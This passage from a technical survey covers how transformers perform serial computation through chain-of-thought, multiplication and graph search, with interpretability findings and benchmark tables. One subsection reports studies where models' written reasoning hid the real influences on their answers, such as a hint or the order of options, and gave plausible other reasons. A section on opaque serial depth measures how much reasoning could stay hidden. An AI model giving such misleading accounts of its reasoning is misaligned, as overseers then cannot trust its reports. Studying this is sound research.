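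A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned the task for branches of three links but not four. Fine-tuned versions of much larger models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, reached five links. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and only a few examples in the prompt, reached seven. The standard for passing was low, because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing at a given length for at least one number of branches.

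The large models could follow longer branches than they could learn from directly. Models trained on branches of six, seven or eight links never did better than chance, but models trained on five links did better than chance on up to eight. On the branches longer than five links, most of their wrong answers were points on the correct branch, so they had apparently followed the right path but stopped too early.

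When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the path from the target back to the center, it solved branches of 20 links, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates. The comparison does not separate two effects of the trace, which gave the model extra serial computation and also showed it the correct intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues think the main difficulty in answering directly is discovering the strategy. They cite work by Saparov and co-workers in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps in one pass because the training data mixed short and long problems. The limit of five or seven steps in Xu and colleagues' experiment therefore comes from this kind of training, and a fixed stack of layers can do more.

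Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* concerns the architectural limit instead. Opaque serial depth, a concept from a paper by Brown-Cohen and co-workers at Google DeepMind, is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through readable text. In an ordinary transformer, such a path ends at the top layer, where the network outputs a token. Opaque serial depth measures how much serial work could stay hidden, while the tests by Greenblatt and by Xu and colleagues show how much of that work models manage on particular tasks.

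### The iteration head

A model with a trace needs a way to carry out the same step again and again on the right data. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found such a mechanism in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. Their tasks all have the form

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the next item of the input and sₜ is the new state. In parity, the state flips whenever the item is 1. In another task, the network multiplies the state by the item, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11. The simplest task is copying the input. The text contains the input, an end marker and then one state per item.

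To write a new state, the network needs the previous state and the matching input item. The previous state is the last token in the text, so it is already at the position where the network is computing. The input item is further back. For the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, the end marker is at position 5. After two steps, the model has written 1 and 1 at positions 6 and 7, and the third state comes about as follows:

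1. The first attention head finds the end marker and copies its position, 5, to the current position, 7.
2. The first feed-forward part computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second attention head fetches the item at position 3, which is a 1.
4. The second feed-forward part combines this item with the previous state, also 1, and the result is 0.

Only the last step depends on the task. The other three deliver the data it needs. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head.

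The attention patterns in their trained networks matched this design and hardly changed with the content of the input. When the researchers forced the attention into the ideal pattern, accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed the first head's focus on the end marker or the second head's focus on the matching item, accuracy fell to nearly random. They also retrained a copying network on parity, changing only its second feed-forward part. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes over the training data, so the mechanism that fetches the data works independently of the rule that processes it.

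This separation may help explain why training on one kind of step-by-step problem makes another faster to learn. Networks trained only on parity took about 1,000 passes over the data to learn it, while networks that first spent 200 passes on the multiplication task needed fewer than 300 in total. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics in a language model's training data could have a similar effect, though they did not test large models.

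Training does not always produce an iteration head. Subtracting positions is hard to learn in networks with short internal vectors, and some learned other solutions, such as fetching items in pairs. A single-layer network also learned to write correct traces for parity. With vectors of only 32 numbers, networks did better on parity questions of up to 32 bits when they answered directly than when they wrote a trace, because adding up a few bits was easier than keeping track of positions.

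The networks were trained and tested on inputs of up to 32 items, and they learned a separate vector for each position. Training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the training range. The rule F applies to inputs of any length, but there is no reason to expect the subtraction in the second step to work on inputs of more than 32 items.

### An automaton in the neurons

Zhang and colleagues studied harder tasks of the same form, each with 60 states. The first is addition on a clock with 60 positions. The second, from Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment, uses 60 rearrangements of five objects. In the third, the order of moves matters, but the task is still in TC0. Single-layer transformers that wrote out each state learned all three tasks for lists of up to 100 moves. Those that answered without a trace failed on longer lists, even with extra pause tokens.

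In one test, each training sequence used moves from only one part of the full set, while the test sequences mixed moves from all parts. The models with a trace still made no errors. A shortcut based only on the list of moves would probably have failed, because such mixtures never occurred in training.

To see how a network performs an update, Zhang and colleagues swapped activity between prompts in a deeper network with GPT-2's architecture. The feed-forward layers mattered much more than the attention heads. The lowest feed-forward layer encodes the next move, and the last three produce the new state. The last layer contributes 72% of the increase in the new state's score.

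There are 60 · 60 = 3,600 possible pairs of a move and a previous state, and exactly 60 of them lead to any given new state. In the last layer, the researchers could assign 90% of the neurons to a particular state. About 15.5% of that layer's neurons matched the 60 pairs for their state exactly. For any two prompts, they then compared the sets of active neurons, A and B, by their overlap:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

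If the network represents states, the overlap should be close to 1 for prompts that lead to the same state and close to 0 for prompts that lead to different states. The average score on these two criteria was 0.991 out of 1. The network thus treats different prompts as the same when they lead to the same state, as an automaton does.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks learn robust algorithms, but their test of length generalization limits that claim. They trained networks without position encodings on sequences of up to 20 moves and compared them with an LSTM, an older type of network that carries an internal state from one item to the next.

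| Number of moves | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a trace | 99% | 98% | 87% | 53% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the usual position encodings, the transformers hardly generalized to longer lists of moves. The 25th update is the same kind of operation as the fifth, with the same 3,600 possible cases, so the difficulty is probably in finding the next move in a longer list. An LSTM doesn't have this problem because it receives the moves one at a time.

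### Whether the written text causes the answer

A model could write correct steps and still get its answer in some other way. One test is to change the trace and see whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues replaced states in the middle of a trace with false ones. Changing the earlier states had almost no effect on the next token, as one would expect if each update uses only the most recent state, but changing the latest state reduced accuracy to about 1.7%.

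So the network depends on the text, but this number doesn't show that it continues correctly from the false state, because accuracy is measured against the true state. The same move always takes two different states to different results, so a network that applied the rule correctly to the false state would score 0%. A network that picked at random among 60 states would score 1.7%, but so would one that updated correctly if the supposedly false state happened to be the true one in a sixtieth of the cases. A better test would count how often the network outputs the state that follows from the false one.

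Zhang and colleagues then included such errors in the training data, and accuracy when the latest written state was false rose to 89.6%. This is probably because the network had already computed the correct state in the pass that should have written it. That pass's internal vector remained available to attention after the researchers replaced the token, and classifiers could partly recover the correct state from the network's later activity. The network's answers are therefore more reliable when the text contains a mistake, but the text no longer fully determines what the network does.

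A network trained on traces with states left out at random learned to skip states itself. Just before it wrote a state, classifiers could already detect that state and the next two in its internal vectors. A single pass can thus do up to three updates, and the model may have computed a state that is missing from the trace. *Ceiling of a Task*, however, proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for inherently serial problems into a few tokens. This includes methods that train a model with written steps and then remove them, as in the multiplication experiments of the next section. But on problems that fit into one pass, erasing the trace need not reduce accuracy.

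Experiments that replace the steps with meaningless tokens are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained with dots or a special pause token solved problems they otherwise could not, and attribute this to greater computational depth. But fixed filler tokens add only parallel computation, not depth (see the section on written traces).

In large models, researchers have mostly tested whether the trace mentions what influenced the answer. Pan and colleagues report several such studies. When Turpin and co-workers changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, the models' answers often changed, but the traces gave other, plausible-sounding reasons. Chen and co-workers inserted the correct answer as a hint, and models often wrote a derivation of that answer without mentioning the hint. Arcuschin and co-workers found traces in which the model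 made a mistake and later used the right value without correcting the mistake in the text.

These results show that a trace can be an incomplete or misleading account of how a model reached its answer, but not that traces are generally unused. A model that has seen the right answer in a hint doesn't need a trace to calculate it. A model that has to find a ball's position after a thousand swaps without a hint does need one, unless the network can do the whole computation in one pass. The silent corrections are more direct evidence about execution, because a model that writes a wrong intermediate result and still reaches the right answer did not carry out the procedure it wrote down.

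A model can also use both routes at once. According to Pan and colleagues, Dutta and co-workers found that when Llama 2 answered questions with written steps, some components worked toward the answer directly from the question while others followed the steps. The two routes merged in the later layers. Corrupting the trace might then have only a partial effect, even though the model reads every step.

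### When heuristic steps make a general algorithm

The neurons in Zhang and colleagues' automaton resemble those that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B. Both respond to certain combinations of inputs and raise the scores of certain outputs. If the arithmetic circuit counts as a bag of heuristics, so could a single update of the automaton. But an update that is correct in all 3,600 cases is enough to process a list of any length, provided the network repeats it on the right data.

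People also execute algorithms with the help of memorized facts. Someone who adds two long numbers on paper only has to add two digits and a carry at each step, and there are only 200 combinations of these. It doesn't matter whether they know the 200 results by heart or work them out with tricks. Likewise, a language model may have unreliable heuristics for numbers up to 1,000 and still add correctly with a trace, if its heuristics are right in the 200 cases the trace requires. The trace makes the procedure general by reducing an unlimited set of problems to a small set of distinct steps.

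This works only if a single step can meet no more than a finite number of kinds of cases and the network handles all of them correctly. A trace that adds two whole numbers in one line fails this condition because longer numbers keep producing new cases. A trace with a large gap between steps fails it too. *Ceiling of a Task* points out that a model that grades a trace in one pass can check a step only if the step follows by a short computation from the input and a limited number of earlier steps. The model that writes the trace has the same limit because it also has only one pass for each token.

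Getting almost every case right isn't enough. Suppose the automaton mishandled one of its 3,600 pairs. A random list of 100 moves would avoid that pair about 97% of the time, so the network would look nearly perfect in an ordinary test. But someone who knew the faulty pair could make the network fail every time with a list of two moves, the first to reach the state and the second to trigger the error.

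The condition also applies to finding the data. At each step, the network must locate the current state and the next piece of input. In a longer text, these are further apart and there are more tokens they could be confused with. If every new distance counts as a new case, there is no limit to the kinds of cases the network must handle, even when the update itself is a small table. The iteration head depends on the positions it saw in training, and the automaton fails a few moves beyond its training range. Huang and colleagues' clock task avoided the problem by giving every state a name to search for, which made the search the same at every length.

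Researchers can check every case of a single step in a puzzle with a small, fixed table of rules, then test the search separately at increasing lengths. They can't check every case for a large model that reasons in ordinary language, because nobody has a list of the cases.

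## Multiplication

Multiplication lies in TC0, but trained models have performed poorly at it, so it is a good test case for separating what a network can express from what it learns in training. Experimenters can also make the numbers as long as they like and check every answer.

### Columns and carries

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. For 1234 × 5678, this gives a₀ = 4, a₁ = 3 and so on, and b₀ = 8, b₁ = 7 and so on. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write long multiplication as

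sₖ = sum of aᵢ · bⱼ over all i and j with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here sₖ is the sum of the one-digit products in column k, rₖ is the carry out of that column, and cₖ is the digit of the answer. The running sum ĉₖ is sₖ plus the incoming carry, and it determines both cₖ and rₖ.

| Column | Products | Sum | Sum with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
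| 0 | 4·8 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4·7 + 3·8 | 52 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4·6 + 3·7 + 2·8 | 61 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4·5 + 3·6 + 2·7 + 1·8 | 60 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3·5 + 2·6 + 1·7 | 34 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2·5 + 1·6 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1·5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 7006652. The last digit needs only one product, 4·8. The middle column adds four products, plus a carry that depends on the six products to its right. The first digit depends on all 16 products, because carries can reach it from every other column. A rough estimate from the leading digits often gives the first digit, but it doesn't help with the middle ones. In this example, the estimate 1200 × 5700 = 6,840,000 gives a first digit of 6 instead of 7, because the product is so close to seven million.

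Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² one-digit products, which is 16 for four digits, 81 for nine and 400 for twenty. Adding the same numbers takes n columns. Chain-of-thought traces for multiplication also grow roughly with n². *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) uses traces that list one row for each digit of the second number and keep a running total of the rows. They take 46 tokens for four-digit numbers, 74 for five, 148 for seven and 246 for nine. These lengths fit the formula 3n² + n − 6, which would give 1,214 tokens for twenty digits.

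### Fragments of earlier computations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers approached five digits. Written steps helped, but accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. In tests by Deng and colleagues, with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 4% of four-digit problems directly and 77% with steps. At five digits it solved none directly and 44% with steps, and at seven digits it solved only 3% even with steps.

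Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to three by three or four by two digits. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones. A version trained to write out long multiplication in a scratchpad showed the same pattern. They then trained both versions far beyond the point where accuracy had stopped rising, at a cost of $50,000 and $40,000, but neither improved on the larger problems.

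To explain this, the team represented each calculation as a graph, with a point for every intermediate value and arrows from the values that go into it. They then asked which parts of the answer a model could get without working through the graph. Their measure is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about a digit Y of the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once some digits X of the question are known. The value is 1 if X determines Y completely, as the last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product. The first digits of the factors also reveal a lot about the first digit of the product. The models learned these patterns both with and without scratchpads, so a partly correct answer is weak evidence that a model has carried out the multiplication.

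Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match fragments of computations seen in training instead of learning a systematic procedure. They also argued that writing out steps could not solve the problem, because a model that generates one token at a time does not represent the task as a whole.

### Removing the steps gradually

If a trace helps only by teaching the network to multiply, the network might not need the trace after training. Implicit chain of thought tests this idea by starting with written steps and then removing them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a second network to predict the internal activity of a model that writes its steps. Deng and colleagues found a simpler method that works better.

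They first train a model on complete traces. For 12 × 34, with all digits in reverse order, the trace is "8 4 + 0 6 3" (48 + 360), followed by the answer "8 0 4". Then they delete the "8" from the training examples, later the "4", and so on from the left until only the question and the answer remain. If z₁, ..., zₘ are the tokens of the trace and s of them are already gone, the model trains to minimize

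−log P(zₛ₊₁, ..., zₘ, answer | question)

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can make training unstable. The team therefore reset the optimizer's running statistics after every deletion and occasionally removed a few more tokens than planned, to make the next stage less abrupt. Training went worse when the team dropped either measure, deleted tokens from the end of the trace, or removed 16 tokens per pass over the data rather than 8.

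The table shows the share of products that GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters, got exactly right after different kinds of training.

| Training | Answers | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete traces | with a trace | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| answers only | directly | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| the 2023 method | directly | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
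| gradual removal | directly | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

At eleven digits, the model could no longer omit the trace entirely. With part of the trace, it still got more than 70% of the problems right and was four times as fast as with the complete trace. Each set of problems contained numbers of a single length, so these results do not show that the model learned a procedure for all lengths.

### Inside a network that learned to multiply

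Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest network in which gradual removal works but ordinary training fails. They found it in a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer, which multiplies two four-digit numbers. Trained from random weights on 80,800 examples, it got 100% of new products right with gradual removal and less than 1% when it trained on questions and answers alone. A network with 12 layers did no better with ordinary training. (The 29% that GPT-2 Small reached in the table above came from a pretrained model with ten times as many examples.)

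The successful network uses its first layer to store products and its second to collect them. Each first-layer head attends to one digit of each factor and stores information about that pair at the current position. The second-layer heads then attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues describe the result as a tree, with pairs of digits as leaves and the output digit as the root.

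For example, the hundreds digit of 1234 × 5678 depends on the products 4·6, 3·7 and 2·8, and on a carry from 4·7, 3·8 and 4·8. The network reads all digits from right to left, so it reaches the 8 of 5678 first and stores the pair (2, 8) there. It stores (3, 7) and (4, 6) at the 6, and (3, 8) and (4, 7) at the position of the answer's last digit. Two heads in the second layer collect these pairs when the network computes the hundreds digit. Bai and colleagues could not fully determine how the network obtains 4·8, which has little effect on this digit.

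Two further tests support this explanation. The team replaced one digit of the question at random and measured how much the scores for each digit of the answer changed. In the successful network, changes affected the answer digits they should, but in the other network many of the expected effects on the middle digits were missing. The team also trained linear readouts to recover the running sum ĉₖ from the internal vectors, which worked much better in the successful network.

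Attention does not multiply numbers. It computes weighted averages, so a head that attends to aᵢ with weight α and to bⱼ with the rest produces approximately

α · A(aᵢ) + (1 − α) · B(bⱼ)

where A(aᵢ) and B(bⱼ) are the vectors that the head reads from the two digits. The set of all such sums is what mathematicians call a Minkowski sum. When Bai and colleagues plotted it in three dimensions, they saw clusters for the values of one digit, and inside each cluster the same pattern again for the other digit. The hundred possible pairs can thus have a hundred different vectors, which is enough for later parts of the network to work out the product.

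The network also arranges single digits in a regular shape. Six terms describe the internal vectors for the digits n = 0 to 9 well:

1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ

In three dimensions, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagonal face and odd digits on the other. Digits that differ by 5 sit directly opposite each other. This arrangement reflects periodic functions, which suit a task in which every output is a remainder modulo 10. Six of these functions account for 84% of the variation in the network's input vectors for digits and 99% in its last layer, compared with about 56% for ten random numbers. The network that failed at multiplication showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

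### Why the middle digits stall

During ordinary training, the network soon learns the first digit and last two digits of the answer, and later the hundreds digit. It never learns the four digits in between. These four digits account for all the remaining error, so they still drive the changes to the weights, but the error stops falling. The trained network gets 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It leveled off after 13 passes over the data, and continuing to 60 made no difference.

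The problem resembles the hidden parity in the section on training. A middle digit of the answer is the remainder of a sum of several products, so a network that uses only some of those products gains little accuracy.

Bai and colleagues tested their diagnosis by giving the network targets for the running sums. They attached a linear readout to two attention heads of the second layer. While the network writes digit i of the answer, the readout of head h produces a number zᵢʰ, and the training objective becomes

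L = L₀ + λ · ½ · Σₕ ⅛ · Σᵢ (zᵢʰ − ĉᵢ)²

where L₀ is the usual error on the answer's digits and λ sets the weight of the addition. In the example above, the targets are 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20, 7 and, for the empty eighth column, 0. With this change the two-layer network reached 99%, without ever seeing a written trace. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inward. Its attention formed a similar tree, along with one head that attended to all the required digits at once.

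The obstacle in this case was learning, not expressivity. The same small architecture, answering in the same format, can multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly, but ordinary training does not produce the weights needed to do this. The successful network still needed help from someone who knew the algorithm, because traces and running sums both contain correct intermediate results. It also writes the answer from right to left, one digit per forward pass, so each pass can use the digits already written. Multiplying four-digit numbers is also far from executing a general multiplication algorithm.

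Other training methods can also overcome the obstacle. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that solved 95% of four-digit and 90% of five-digit problems directly. Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9% by reversing the digits, adding layers, starting with short problems and balancing the training examples.

### Numbers in a line and numbers in a grid

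Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long distances between related digits come from writing both numbers in one line and processing them all at once. Wei rejects the explanation that multiplication is hard because each digit depends on distant parts of the input. A schoolchild who multiplies on paper looks only at neighboring digits.

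To demonstrate this, Wei puts two binary numbers into a grid whose cell (i, j) contains the product aᵢ · bⱼ. At each step, every value moves one cell diagonally toward the first column, so all products for the same position of the answer end up in the same cell. Each cell in the first column divides its sum by 2, keeps the remainder, and passes the quotient to the next cell as a carry. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the sums for each position are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Carrying gives 100011, which is 35.

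A neural cellular automaton, which applies one small network to every cell and its immediate neighbors, learned this rule with only 321 parameters. It trained on single steps from problems with 2 to 6 bits. When Wei repeated the step until nothing changed, it got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits. The test used 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths, so it could have missed rare long carries like those that made the Neural GPU described in the first section fail.

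This result shows that a network can multiply without connecting distant positions if the input has a suitable layout and the number of steps can grow. But the grid already contains every one-bit product in the right place, and finding the pairs to multiply was the main function of the attention tree in Bai and colleagues' network. The layout alone is also not enough, because small transformers learned the single step perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes this failure to attention, whose weights change with the number of cells, and regards layout and architecture as a single choice.

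A language model reads a multiplication problem as a line of text, so digits it must combine can be far apart. A chain of thought is one way to bring them closer. For example, the model can write a partial product next to the running total, though it still has to find the right digits for each new row.

### Reasoning-trained models without tools

Since 2023, the numbers that models can multiply without written reasoning have grown by only a digit or two. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but that five-digit multiplications are too hard even for frontier models.

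The range of numbers that models can multiply has grown much faster with long reasoning traces. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng reports that OpenAI's o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, while GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, already struggled with four. He contrasts this with a student who learns to multiply nine-digit numbers and can then easily multiply ten-digit ones.

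An informal check suggests that the limit had moved further by mid-2026. In *LLM Mental Math*, the developer sanand0 (2025) asked models to compute seven products of increasing size, five times each. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest one, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. The comparison over time is unreliable because the 2025 program rounded the correct answer to the hardest problem and sanand0 did not retest the older models.

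The best measurements come from *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026). Mohsenvand fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance, then on 31 October 2026 asked ten language models for sums and products, with 20 random problems per length. The large models ran at a high reasoning setting and could write up to 32,768 tokens. The table shows how many of the 20 products at each length they got exactly right.

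| Model | 4 digits | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
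| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

At 20 digits, Mistral-Large-4 and GLM-5.3 failed only when they ran out of tokens before finishing, while Gemma 4 31B always finished but gave 15 wrong answers. The models that got all 20 problems right could still fail on up to about 14% of such problems, at the 95% confidence level.

Bai and colleagues warn that proprietary models may use tools when they multiply. This is less likely in Mohsenvand's test, because he used the proprietary models through their APIs, where a model normally has a calculator only if the user supplies one.

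*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an earlier study, found a much lower limit. Frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, and all models failed at 15 digits. Differences in models, reasoning settings and token limits could explain the gap, and a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without these details.

The new results contradict one prediction by Dziri and colleagues, that written steps could not help transformers combine memorized fragments on large problems. The models can have seen only a tiny share of all 20-digit problems, but they may well have seen all the fragments, such as 7 × 8 = 56 or the addition of a carry. As the previous section explained, a general algorithm can consist of such small memorized steps, so matching fragments is compatible with following a procedure. These scores do not establish length generalization, though, because we do not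 have access to the training data.

### What the errors look like

The same models that multiplied perfectly made mistakes in long additions. On sums of two 1,000-digit numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 and Gemini 4 Argon got 9. Most of Gemini's errors were unfinished calculations. The other two models always finished, and their wrong answers had the same form as their right ones. Some of these wrong answers differed from the correct sum in one digit and others in hundreds. A 1,000-digit sum needs 1,000 column additions, compared with 400 one-digit products for a 20-digit multiplication, and the model has to find each pair of digits in a much longer text.

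In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) classified addition errors in somewhat older models. They gave each model 100 random sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for "just the answer". Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most of the errors were of two types.

In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number relative to the other. Shifting the first number in 555,555 + 123,456 by one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. The team counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of such a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to only 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For example, it may begin the answer to 11 + 19 with 2 instead of 3.

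| Model | Misalignment or close carry, share of all errors | More common type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment |

Misalignment partly depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, which leaves a shorter group at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate at lengths such as 30, 33 and 36 digits than at the lengths in between. But splitting numbers into single digits doesn't solve the problem, because models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall.

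Close carry errors look largely like independent accidents. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it solves a problem with n of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a sum of 75-digit numbers has around 15. On problems with exactly 15, the number of correct close carries before the first error often followed this simple model, though several language models did better on the last close carry than it predicts.

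A model that writes its answer from left to right has to predict each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. An approximate method, like the heuristic circuits for addition in the previous section, would go wrong mainly in borderline cases. However, a model asked for only the answer may still reason internally first, so these errors may come from a mixture of direct answers and hidden traces. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, prevents hidden reasoning more strictly by cutting off the output after ten tokens.

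Errors in multiplication also depend on the method. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between doing long multiplication digit by digit, splitting one factor into convenient parts, and rounding a factor and then correcting the result. For 47 × 36, rounding gives 50 × 36 − 3 × 36 = 1800 − 108 = 1692. If the model omits the correction, it answers 1800. If it splits 36 into 30 and 6 but omits the second product, it answers 1410. Each method needs a different number of products, carries and corrections, so numbers of the same length can require very different amounts of work. sanand0 saw OpenAI's o3-mini use the rounding method when it replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766.

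Difficulty depends more on the operation than on the length of the numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that models can handle large numbers in addition but not in multiplication, and attributes this to the n² partial products needed to multiply two n-digit numbers.

### Small models trained on exact traces

The training data of commercial models is unknown, so several researchers have trained small models on complete, computer-generated traces of long multiplication or a similar method. The three 2026 studies in the table differ in how much of the work they leave to the network.

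| | Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* | Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* | Mohsenvand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 layers, 49 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters |
| Numbers | 1 to 3 digits × 2 digits | 4 to 6 digits × 1 digit | tested up to 20 × 20 digits |
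| Correct | 11.2% at best | 42.1% | all 120 |
| Outside program | none | asks the model to continue until it has finished | chooses what the model sees at each step and records its output |

Kasliwal's traces split both numbers by place value, list all the partial products and add them in a single line. For 983 × 43, the model correctly wrote 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. After further training, the same network added two numbers of up to three digits with about 99% accuracy. Kasliwal argues that adding so many numbers at once exceeds what six layers can represent. The experiment does not show this, since addition of many numbers is in TC0 and the network may not have learned it.

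Kasliwal proposes adding the partial products one at a time but did not test it. The traces of Deng and colleagues already work this way, and GPT-2 Small solved nine-digit problems perfectly with them. That model was larger than Kasliwal's and had 808,000 examples for a single task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. But it shows that the failure on two- and three-digit numbers is not a general limit of small models.

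Ben Slama and Armetta first taught their model the component skills: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit and attaching a digit to the left of a number. Then they fine-tuned it on 1,800 complete traces. It reached 42.1% accuracy, compared with 13.5% for a model trained only on the complete traces. The outside program checks only whether the trace has ended, not whether it contains mistakes.

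Before the final stage of training, the model performed the components with at least 99% accuracy. If component errors were independent and the only cause of failure, the model would get a five-digit number right about 91% of the time. Most failures therefore probably occurred when the model was combining the components, keeping track of its place or finishing the trace. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 200 test problems.

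Mohsenvand takes these tasks away from the network. The calculation is written on an image of squared paper. At each step, the network receives an operation and three cells, such as a digit of each factor and the carry, but not the earlier steps. In one forward pass, it outputs a digit, a new carry and the next operation. An ordinary program writes these down and moves to the next three cells.

There are only 2,446 possible views across all the operations, 1,553 of them for multiplication. The model handled 12 of the 2,446 correctly before training and all of them afterward. Mohsenvand checked every one on the laptop that runs the system. He also proved that a network that handles every view correctly gets the right answer for numbers of any length, provided that the outside program is correct. When the untrained model wrote its own trace, it solved 3 of the 220 sums and products in the comparison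 and ran out of tokens on the rest.

The network and the program execute the algorithm together, with the network producing every digit of the result and the program finding the data. The automaton and the iteration head of the previous section failed at finding the data on longer inputs. Mohsenvand also proved that the guarantee depends on this division of work. If each step can read the earlier steps, as in an ordinary trace, no finite set of tests can provide the guarantee. An attention head could have a small interfering effect that is harmless in every test but grows with the length of the text and causes an error in a longer calculation.

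## Finding paths in graphs

Each step of a graph search depends on what the search has found so far, whereas in long multiplication the lengths of the two numbers determine in advance which digits to combine at each step. If the usual conjectures hold, no model with a fixed number of layers can decide in a single pass whether a path exists for graphs of every size, so a chain of thought should help. How much it helps depends on whether it records the search or only the result.

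### A search written out

Suppose a prompt lists seven one-way links in random order,

(4, 7) (1, 2) (5, 8) (3, 5) (2, 4) (1, 3) (3, 6)

and asks for a path from 1 to 8. Breadth-first search visits every point one link away from the start, then every point two links away, and so on. It takes the points in the order in which it found them, looks up all the links that start there and notes the new points.

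| Point | Links lead to | Found but not yet examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 8 | goal found |

A model can write this search as a short trace:

1: 2 3, 2: 4, 3: 5 6, 4: 7, 5: 8

The trace doesn't need the table's last column because the next point to examine is always the earliest one that appears after a colon but has not yet appeared before one. The model recovers the path by reading backward. It finds 8 in the entry for 5, 5 in the entry for 3, and 3 in the entry for 1, so the answer is 1, 3, 5, 8.

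For each entry in the trace, the model finds the next point, finds all the links that start there, and leaves out points it has already found. None of these steps requires following more than one link. For a graph of 1,000 points, the trace contains at most about 2,000 point numbers, but the model has to pick the right links out of the whole list of links for every entry.

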